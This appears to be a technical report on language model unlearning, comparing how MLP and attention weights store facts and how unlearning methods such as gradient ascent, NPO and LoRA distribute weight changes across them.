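# MLP and Attention Weights as Targets of Language Model Unlearning

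## Transformer weights and what unlearning changes

Language model unlearning means retraining a model to stop producing chosen knowledge, such as a private person's details or advice that would help somebody build a biological weapon, while otherwise behaving as before. Training the model again from scratch without the offending data reliably removes the knowledge, but costs far too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model.

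In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, most of those weights belong to attention modules, which copy information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Researchers often say that MLPs store facts and attention moves them to the position where the model produces its answer. Whether unlearning supports this description depends on which weights it changes.

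### Inside one block

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that many unlearning experiments use, the vector has 4,096 numbers. It passes through a stack of 32 blocks, each containing one attention module and one MLP, and every module adds its output to it. This running vector is the *residual stream*, an idea that the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write the step through block $\ell$ as

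$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + A^{\ell} + M^{\ell},$$

where $A$ is the attention output and $M$ the MLP output. Within a Llama block attention goes first, so the MLP reads a stream that already contains what attention has just added. After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention has four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the stream at position $i$ into a query, and the key matrix $W_K$ turns the stream at each position $j$ up to $i$ into a key. The better a query matches a key, the more position $i$ draws from position $j$. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts the content to copy, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the mixture back into the residual stream:

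$$A_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

The softmax makes the proportions $a_{ij}$ positive and sum to one. This formula describes a single attention head, with queries and keys of length $d_h$. Llama-2-7B runs 32 heads in parallel in each block, each with its own slice of the four matrices, and adds up their outputs. Updating the query or key matrix changes the proportions $a_{ij}$, while updating the value or output matrix changes what a head copies from each position.

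The MLP in a Llama model has three matrices, called gate, up and down. The gate and up matrices each expand the stream from 4,096 numbers to 11,008, one for each MLP neuron, and the down matrix brings the result back to 4,096. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for this design, which looks like this with vectors written as rows:

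$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big[\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big]\,W_{\text{down}}.$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs nearly unchanged and squashes large negative ones towards zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The bracket comes out as 11,008 numbers $m_1, \dots, m_n$. Multiplying them by the down matrix is the same as taking its rows $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and adding them up in those amounts:

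$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\, v_i.$$

Each $v_i$ is a *value vector*, the fixed vector that neuron $i$ adds to the residual stream, and each $m_i$ is an *MLP coefficient*, which scales that vector. Despite the name, value vectors are unrelated to attention's value matrix. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) introduced this decomposition for an older MLP with two matrices. Hong and colleagues extend it to Llama by treating the gate and up matrices together as the part that computes the coefficients.

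The value vectors are weights, so they stay the same for every input, but the model computes the coefficients for each token from the gate and up matrices and the current residual stream. An unlearning update to attention or to any earlier block can therefore change an MLP's coefficients without changing the MLP's own weights.

### Counting the weights

*Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024), a paper on training with long texts, lists the shape of every matrix in two Llama models. In a Llama-2-7B block, the four attention matrices are each 4,096 by 4,096, for a total of 67.1 million weights. The MLP has three matrices with 4,096 × 11,008 weights each, for a total of 135.3 million. Before any unlearning, the MLP therefore holds 67% of the block's weights.

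MLPs traditionally hold two-thirds of the weights in each layer. Geva and colleagues counted $8d^2$ MLP weights and $4d^2$ attention weights per layer for the older MLP with $4d$ neurons, where $d$ is the dimension of the residual stream. The gated design needs a third matrix, and *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) explains that its inventors proposed cutting the number of neurons to about $\tfrac{8}{3}d$ to keep the total the same. Llama-2-7B is close to this ratio, with $2.69d$ neurons. OLMo-7B, an open model used in later experiments, has 11,008 neurons per MLP like Llama-2-7B, according to *OLMo* (2024), so its weights are split between MLP and attention in the same proportions.

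Newer models have moved away from the MLP holding two-thirds of a block's weights. Llama-3-8B has only eight key/value heads for its 32 query heads, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says makes inference faster and the memory cache smaller. This cuts the key and value matrices to 4,096 by 1,024 each. Its MLP is also wider, with 14,336 neurons. Together, these changes reduce attention to 41.9 million weights per block and increase the MLP to 176.2 million, raising the MLP's share of the block to 81%.

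The same arithmetic works for the Qwen models, a Chinese open family. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists their dimensions. In the Qwen rows below, the head size is assumed to be the stream length divided by the number of query heads.

| Model | Attention weights per block | MLP weights per block | MLP part of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
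| Llama-2-7B | 67.1 million | 135.3 million | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 million | 176.2 million | 81% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41.9 million | 151.0 million | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 million | 203.7 million | 87% |

Mixture-of-experts models have an even larger share of their weights in the MLPs. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 has 128 small MLPs in each block, so attention has less than 4% of the block's weights. Each token passes through eight of these MLPs.

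These proportions affect how every later comparison should be read. A module type's *update share* is the fraction of the total squared weight change that falls in modules of that type. If unlearning changed every weight in a block by the same typical amount, the MLPs' update share would still be 67% in Llama-2-7B and 81% in Llama-3-8B. A measured share of 75% would therefore mean that the method changed MLP weights more than attention weights, on average, in Llama-2-7B, but less in Llama-3-8B. The proportions also matter for experiments that train one kind of module and freeze the other, because training only the MLPs in Llama-3-8B involves 4.2 times as many weights as training only attention.

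### What the training does

An unlearning run needs a *forget set*, the data whose influence on the model should be removed, and usually a *retain set*, data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal result as a model trained only on the retain set. This definition is clear when the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set, but for knowledge from pretraining, the retain set is in practice a small sample of text that someone has to choose.

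The oldest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set $F$, by minimizing

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues showed in a toy classifier that an example the model has already forgotten still produces about as large a gradient as before. In their language model runs, general performance soon fell to zero and the output became gibberish.

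*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set $R$ as a counterweight:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This helps, but the forget term still has no lower bound. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, proved that when ascent drives a plain MLP classifier's loss to infinity, either the last layer's weights or its gradients must grow without limit. In their language model experiments, the weights kept growing excessively even with the retain term. The raw size of a weight change therefore depends a good deal on when the researchers stopped the run, and update shares are a fairer comparison.

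*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) fixes the floor. Zhang and colleagues took a standard loss for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, dropped the preferred answer, and treated each item in the forget set as a rejected one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

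Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $r$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the factor is 1, so NPO begins like gradient ascent. The updates then shrink automatically as unlearning proceeds. With $\beta = 1$, an answer whose probability has dropped to a hundredth of its old value gets an update only about 2% as large as under gradient ascent. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the factor approaches 1 for any $r$, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Researchers often add a retain term to NPO as well.

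Other methods scramble the model's internal vectors for inputs about the target knowledge, instead of acting directly on answer probabilities. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) classifies these methods as a separate family.

All of these losses can train the weights directly, or they can train a LoRA. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices,

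$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k},$$

with a rank $r$ (a different $r$ from the ratio above) much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from the original model. Each matrix then has $(d+k)r$ trainable numbers where it used to have $dk$, and this changes the balance between the modules. With the same rank on all seven matrices of a block, MLPs get 58% of the trainable numbers in Llama-2-7B and about 68% in Llama-3-8B, well below their 67% and 81% of the full weights. It also matters which matrices get an adapter in the first place. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention and left the MLPs frozen, for simplicity and to save parameters, so a result "with LoRA" means little until one knows where the adapters were.

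### Measuring whether a model has forgotten

The usual testbed is TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto standard for the field. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors do not exist, researchers can also train a comparison model without any data about the ones to be forgotten. TOFU's *forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the two models' answers on the forget set, and a high value means that the test detects no difference between them. Its *model utility* combines scores on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general world facts. But invented facts have to be added through a few rounds of fine-tuning, and they may not end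 up in the same weights as facts from pretraining.

For damage to general ability, many papers use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, on which guessing scores 25%.

A model can score well on such tests after either suppression or erasure. *Suppression* stops a model from stating a fact that it still encodes, while *erasure* removes the encoding. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds an intermediate category for knowledge that has weakened without disappearing, and warns that suppressed knowledge may return under adversarial prompts. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes that recent taxonomies classify methods by whether they aim for suppression or erasure.

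*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that suppression can be shallow, using an experiment in which unlearning had mostly taught a model not to begin its answer. The researchers asked the unlearned model for the name of an invented author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. Then they asked again and supplied the opening words of the answer, stopping just before the name. Supplying these openings raised the leak rate across the test questions to about 90%.

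The sum of value vectors gives a rough picture of how this can happen. Suppose a value vector carries part of a fact. Unlearning could rewrite the vector, which would be a step towards erasure. It could also leave the vector unchanged and reduce its coefficient to near zero on the forget set's questions, by changing the gate matrix, the up matrix or an earlier attention module. The model would stop stating the fact either way, but in the second case any prompt that raises the coefficient again would bring the content back.

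Two questions remain for the experiments. In *unconstrained unlearning*, where all of the model's weights may change, how much of the change occurs in MLPs and how much in attention, and does the MLPs' share differ from the 67% or 81% predicted by size alone? In *restricted unlearning*, where only chosen modules may change, how well does a model forget, and how much else does it lose, when those modules are only MLPs or only attention modules?

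## The account in which MLPs store facts and attention moves them

A common view, the *storage-and-transfer account*, is that MLPs store facts and attention moves them. This seems to be a reason to expect MLPs to make up a larger share of the weight change in unlearning than their size alone predicts. The account grew out of four studies from 2020 to 2023. None involved unlearning, and all used models with at most six billion parameters.

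### MLPs as key-value memories

Geva and colleagues, who introduced the decomposition into value vectors in 2020, compared an MLP to a memory with keys and values. In the two-matrix MLP they studied, each neuron has a *key*, which is a vector from the first matrix. The better the residual stream matches the key, the larger the neuron's coefficient. If a key matches a certain kind of text, and the neuron's value vector promotes the words that usually follow such text, the pair works like an entry in a lookup table.

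They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on the WikiText-103 text collection. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that produced the highest coefficients. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and most of the passages fitted a pattern they had found. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as the same last word. Keys in the upper layers more often matched a topic, and one in the top layer matched text about television shows.

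The researchers applied the model's output matrix to each value vector, as if it were the whole residual stream, to see which next token it promoted most. They compared this token with the word that followed the passage that best matched the corresponding key. In the upper layers the two agreed up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. In layers 1 to 10 they almost never agreed.

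This is far better than chance, but most value vectors still did not promote the expected word. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the MLP's top token differed from the top token of every value vector. So a fact is probably not stored in one value vector that unlearning could find and delete. The study also examined patterns in running text, not facts such as where somebody was born.

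### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Direct evidence about facts came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researchers record all the internal vectors. In the next run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer, "Seattle". In the last run they add the same noise but put one recorded vector back at a chosen token and layer. The *indirect effect* of that vector is the probability it restores to the correct answer $o$:

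$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noise, restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o).$$

The model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

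Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream in a low layer while freezing the later MLPs at their values from the noisy run, and the restoration lost its effect. Freezing attention in the same way did not remove the effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

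Tracing shows where information passes through during a run, which may not be where the weights store it. To test storage, the researchers developed *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), which writes a new fact into the down matrix $W$ of one MLP. They first computed a vector of MLP coefficients $k_*$ for the subject, averaged over several short texts ending in its name. Then they searched for an MLP output $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer. With vectors written as rows, the edit is

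$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{C^{-1}k_*^{\top}\,(v_* - k_*W)}{k_*\,C^{-1}k_*^{\top}}.$$

The new matrix maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes which coefficients tend to occur together in ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the effect of the change on common combinations, to limit interference with other facts. ROME adds a multiple of one fixed vector to every value vector, and the multiple differs between value vectors.

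The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they wrote for the purpose. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the old answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalized best around layer 18, near where tracing had found the largest effect.

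Meng and colleagues also tried editing attention. They fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices in layer 33 so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It did so when prompted with the original wording, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still described the tower as a symbol of France. A model edited with ROME described the tower as the symbol of Rome.

This looks like the difference between changing a stored fact and changing how a model states it, but the two edits also used different algorithms. The attention edit was fine-tuning with a tight limit on how far each weight could move. A similarly constrained fine-tuning baseline in the paper's main comparison succeeded on only 48.7% of paraphrases, so the algorithm may explain some of the attention edit's failure.

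### From a name to a sport in three stages

A year later, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the steps a model takes from the subject to the answer. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, testing each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly. They described three stages: subject enrichment, relation propagation and attribute extraction. The prompt "Joe Montana plays the sport of", with the answer "football", shows how these would work.

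**Subject enrichment** happens at "Montana", the last token of the name. On its own, this token could equally refer to the state. The MLPs in the early layers add information associated with the person to the stream. When the researchers translated GPT-J's stream for Joe Montana at layer 22 into tokens, the top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

A general measure of enrichment is the share of the top 50 tokens at a position that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, this share rose to nearly 50%, much higher than at other positions. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at that token reduced the share by about 88% in GPT-2. Doing the same with attention reduced it by less than 30%.

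**Relation propagation** carries the meaning of "plays the sport" to the last token, "of", where the model produces its answer. The evidence comes from *attention knockout*, which stops one position from drawing on another by setting the attention between them to zero over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the last position's attention to words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, and this effect appeared in later layers than the first. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation before the information about Joe Montana.

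**Attribute extraction** then takes "football" from the stream at "Montana" and brings it to "of". Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top token in a module's output at the last position matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2, attention modules did this at some layer for 68.2% of prompts, and MLPs for 31.3%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens in the subject's stream just before an attention module extracted it, so attention was not just copying the strongest token there. Feeding attention an early-layer version of the subject reduced the extraction rate by up to half, which shows that extraction also depended on enrichment.

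Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Fact Finding*, examined the athlete case in much more detail. They chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the open model Pythia 2.8B gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. They found that attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of an athlete's name at the name's last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn the name into a representation of the athlete from which a linear readout can recover the sport. Later, a few attention heads, especially head 20 in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

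In this report, *fact-lookup MLPs* are the MLPs that add a subject's attributes to the residual stream at the subject's position, and *extraction heads* are the attention heads that carry an attribute to the position where the model answers.

To check each role, the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a readout built from the weights of head 20 and the output weights for the three sports. This simplified model identified the right sport for 98% of the athletes, compared with 100% for the full model. The same readout was already about 90% accurate when applied to the stream at layer 6.

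Next they removed all the text before the name and replaced attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with averages, so the lookup had to happen in the MLPs. Accuracy still reached 85% at layer 6 and 94% with more MLP layers. This is probably the clearest evidence that MLPs store facts and attention moves them, though it covers only one relation with three possible answers. Even here, the team could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or to one layer.

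### Attention heads that encode facts

The same 2023 study by Geva and colleagues also contains evidence against a clean division. An attention head's value and output matrices together form a linear map from what the head receives to what it adds to the stream. The researchers used this map to compute, for every pair of tokens, how strongly the head turns one into the other:

$$G = E^{\top} W_V W_O\, E,$$

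where $E$ holds the token embeddings. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head in which the correct answer was among the ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 the mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the busiest heads contained hundreds each.

A head like this could turn "Montana" into "football" without an MLP. The test is only approximate, because real heads receive enriched streams instead of raw token embeddings. Still, it suggests that a sizeable minority of facts are at least partly duplicated in attention.

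*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides the heads involved in recall by what they attend to. Subject heads attend to the subject and extract its attributes, even those irrelevant to the prompt. Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a whole list of sports. Mixed heads do both. The model adds up these contributions, and the right answer scores highest because several of them promote it. If so, weakening just one contribution might be enough for unlearning to make another answer score highest. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) has since found that how much the features for a relation concentrate in individual heads depends on how specific the relation is.

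The division between MLPs and attention may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared interventions on attention and MLPs in several families. In Qwen-based models, unlike GPT-based ones, early attention layers affected factual answers more than MLPs did. The paper concludes that Qwen-based models hold factual associations more in attention than in MLPs. But early attention also joins the parts of a name, at least in Pythia, and disrupting that step would damage recall wherever the fact was stored.

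### Where tracing finds a fact and where edits work

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that editing facts in GPT-J does not work best in the layers that tracing points to. It should work best there if tracing reveals where the model stores a fact. They traced 652 facts through the MLP layers, then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine layers. At layer 6, the default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

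ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues measured success on paraphrases or on similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL. They also tried a task closer to unlearning, in which the edit had to lower the probability of the true answer. Across all their tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

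They suggest this happens because information accumulates in the residual stream over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others add. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

For unlearning, this means that a successful weight change does not show where the fact was stored. But the study compared MLP layers only with each other, so it leaves open whether they are better targets than attention modules. It also used the model's output to judge whether a fact had been removed, and output cannot show whether the fact was erased or only suppressed.

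### Moving weights between models

A more direct way to look for storage is to take weights from a model that has learned a fact and put them into one that has not. If the fact comes along, those weights must carry at least some of it. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, did this with ordinary fine-tuning, not unlearning. They taught Llama 3, Gemma, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B invented facts about which actors had appeared together in which films. Then they built hybrids whose weights could differ from token to token:

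$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases}\theta_c^{\text{pretrained}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=0,\\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=1.\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is a weight matrix, $t$ is a token position, and $\gamma$ is what the researchers choose to graft. Unlike knockout or restoration, grafting changes how the model computes at a position without overwriting the information that has already reached it.

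Grafting all the fine-tuned weights at two places, the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while grafting them everywhere else recovered almost none. Sometimes either place was enough on its own. The result at the name fits subject enrichment well. The result at the last token is harder to reconcile with the storage-and-transfer account, because the model could recall a film partner there even though the pretrained weights had processed the name.

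To find which modules made this late recall possible, Nief and colleagues had to separate knowing a fact from knowing the type of sentence, so they trained a second model on sentences of the same form that did not teach the tested facts. In this model, grafting the attention output matrices and the MLPs at the last token worked nearly as well as grafting all of attention and the MLPs. In Gemma and Llama 3, the last quarter of the layers accounted for most of the effect. Leaving out the output matrices clearly reduced accuracy, which surprised the researchers. The new facts therefore depended on late MLPs as well as early ones, and on part of attention. Late recall was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, two of the models behind the original account.

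*Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of module in a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA on profiles of invented people to answer questions such as where the person in a picture lives. They then transplanted the fine-tuned MLP weights, the attention weights or both into the original model, and measured the increase in the log-probability of the correct answers. MLP weights alone produced about 80% of the increase from transplanting both, and attention weights alone produced 58%.

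The 80% for MLPs and 58% for attention add up to 138% because the two effects overlap. Once the MLP weights are in place, adding the attention weights contributes only the remaining 20%. In the opposite order, attention contributes 58% and the MLPs add 42%. Since the MLPs' contribution depends on the order, 80% is not the fraction of the knowledge that sits in MLPs. Averaging the two orders gives 61% for MLPs and 39% for attention.

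Ko and colleagues attribute the overlap to attention holding a smaller, partly overlapping share of the identity information. But some of the overlap may have little to do with identity. Their score covers every token of the answer, including stock phrasing such as "The person currently resides in", which either set of weights could have learned. They compare against the original model, which had seen none of these profiles, so they lack the control for sentence form that Nief and colleagues used. Log-probability also cannot rise above zero, so once one set of weights has made the answer likely, there is less room for improvement.

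Both transplant studies examine facts that researchers added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, so the results may apply better to tests like TOFU than to the removal of facts learned in pretraining.

### Three predictions for unlearning

If the storage-and-transfer account is right, **erasing a fact should require changing MLP weights**. As long as the fact-lookup MLPs add "football" to the residual stream whenever they process "Joe Montana", changes in later layers cannot remove the encoding. Early attention is a possible exception because the lookup fails if attention doesn't combine the parts of the name, but disrupting that step would probably damage recall for many other people too. An attention-only method that removed a fact beyond recovery while sparing similar facts would be evidence against the account. Changing only the MLPs might also be insufficient, because the heads that map names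 directly to attributes might retain a copy of the fact.

**Attention-only unlearning should suppress a fact but leave it encoded.** If training stopped the extraction heads from carrying "football" to the last token, the model would no longer give the answer, but the stream at "Montana" would still contain it. A readout like the one Google DeepMind's team built should find it there, and a differently worded prompt or a little retraining might bring the answer back. This prediction should hold less well for facts that attention heads encode themselves, and perhaps for Qwen-based models in general.

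Training on a loss computed only from outputs does not specifically target the weights that store a fact. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO all compute their losses from the probabilities of answers, so the gradient for each weight depends on how much changing that weight would change those probabilities. This is true whether the weight stores the fact, transfers it or helps to override it. The editing results of Hase and colleagues suggest that edits to many different weights can change a model's answer.

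An unconstrained unlearning run might therefore put well over 67% of its weight change into Llama-2-7B's MLPs without erasing the target fact. Checking this requires experiments that undo parts of the change to see whether the fact returns, or that train only the fact-lookup MLPs to see whether the fact is harder to recover.

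## How unconstrained unlearning divides its weight changes

When no weights are frozen, the loss and the optimizer determine how far each weight moves. MLPs hold about 67% of the combined MLP and attention weights in Llama-2-7B and 81% in Llama-3-8B, so an MLP share of the update well above those figures would fit the view that MLPs store the facts. But few unlearning papers seem to measure changes by module, and those that do use different measures, which can give conflicting results for the same run.

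### Measures that can disagree

An update share depends both on how many weights a module type has and on how far they moved. Let $U$ be the MLPs' update share in a block. If the modules of one type have $N$ weights with a root-mean-square change of $c$, their squared changes add up to $Nc^2$, and

$$\frac{U}{1-U} = \frac{N_{\text{MLP}}}{N_{\text{attn}}}\left(\frac{c_{\text{MLP}}}{c_{\text{attn}}}\right)^2.$$

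When the update share is 75%, the left side equals 3. Llama-2-7B has 2.02 times as many MLP weights as attention weights, so its typical MLP weight must have moved 22% further than its typical attention weight. In Llama-3-8B the ratio is 4.2, so the same share means that the typical MLP weight moved 15% less than the typical attention weight.

Another measure is relative change, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F / \lVert W\rVert_F$, which compares the size of a matrix's change with the matrix's original size. Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A matrix with small weights can have the largest relative change in the model while contributing little to the total change.

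Some researchers instead rank all weights by how much they changed and check whether the top ones are in attention or the MLPs. Suppose that every weight in a Llama-2-7B block moved by one unit, except for 1% of the attention weights, which moved by five. The 671,000 most-changed weights would then all be in attention, but the block's MLP would still account for 62% of the total squared change.

Researchers train a mask by leaving the model's weights fixed and learning an on/off switch for each one, with a penalty that keeps the number switched off small. This finds a small set of weights whose removal changes the model's answers, but they may not be the weights that an unlearning run would change most.

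The MLPs' share of the total change also depends on how the norms are added up. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), a study of multimodal models, sums the unsquared norms of the LoRA changes in each layer. This gives several small matrices a larger share of the total than squaring the norms first would. If every weight in a Llama-2-7B block changed equally, the MLP would account for 55% of the unsquared total and 67% of the squared one. The study found larger changes in later layers, as did *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), which plots changes in the query, key and value matrices of Llama-3.2 1B.

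### Why Adam pulls update shares towards size

Plain gradient descent moves each weight by its gradient $g$ times a learning rate $\eta$, so after one step a module's update share equals its share of the squared gradient. If the loss were much more sensitive to MLP weights, the MLP update share would reflect this directly.

Language model training usually relies on Adam, or on AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

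$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2, \qquad \Delta\theta_t = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, typically $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. On the first step, the corrected averages are just $g$ and $g^2$, so

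$$\Delta\theta_1 = -\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon} \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

In the first step of Adam, the size of the gradient cancels out, so every weight whose gradient is much larger than $\epsilon$ in magnitude moves by $\eta$. A module with $N$ weights therefore has a squared change of $N\eta^2$, and its share of the update equals its share of the weights. MLPs hold 67% of the weights in a Llama-2-7B block, so they receive 67% of the change regardless of where the target facts are stored.

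Later steps can separate the modules, mainly through how consistent the gradients are. A weight that always gets pushed the same way travels far, while one that gets pushed back and forth stays near its starting point. Ignoring Adam's averaging, and treating every step as having size $\eta$, the expected squared change after $T$ steps is

$$\eta^2\big[T + T(T-1)\rho\big],$$

where $\rho$ measures how well the directions of different steps agree. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are random. With $T=1$, $\rho$ drops out. With 50 steps, a $\rho$ of 0.10 in the MLPs and 0.05 in attention would raise the MLPs' update share in Llama-2-7B from 67% to 78%.

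Runs this short are realistic. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with AdamW for 50 steps in most of their experiments on changing facts. In much longer runs the $T^2\rho$ part dominates, and the MLP share of the weight change can move further from the MLP share of the weights. Even then, a high MLP share of the change would show that the gradients pushed MLP weights more steadily, not that those weights matter more for the fact.

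LoRA changes how the first step divides the weight change between the MLPs and attention. Its matrix $B$ starts at zero, which makes the first gradient for $A$ zero, so only $B$ moves on that step. Common software starts $A$ with rows of about the same length for every weight matrix. The squared change in each weight matrix is then roughly proportional to its number of outputs, which is the number of rows in $B$. With the same rank everywhere, the MLPs get about 61% of the first squared change in Llama-2-7B and 76% in Llama-3-8B.

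### A baseline from ordinary fine-tuning

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of medical models, shows that the MLP and attention shares of weight change can be close even after a full training process. It compared two general models with the medical models that other teams had trained from them through ordinary fine-tuning, which adds abilities instead of removing them.

One pair was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. The MLPs had 87.8% of the squared change, but they also had 87.4% of the weights compared. By the formula above, the typical MLP weight changed only about 2% more than the typical attention weight, so the MLPs' large share of the change is not strong evidence that medical knowledge went into them.

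In the other pair, Gemma-3-4B and MedGemma-4B, the attention matrices had the clearest peaks in relative change, but the MLPs accounted for a large share of the squared change. Reporting only one of these measures would mislead readers about where training had changed the weights.

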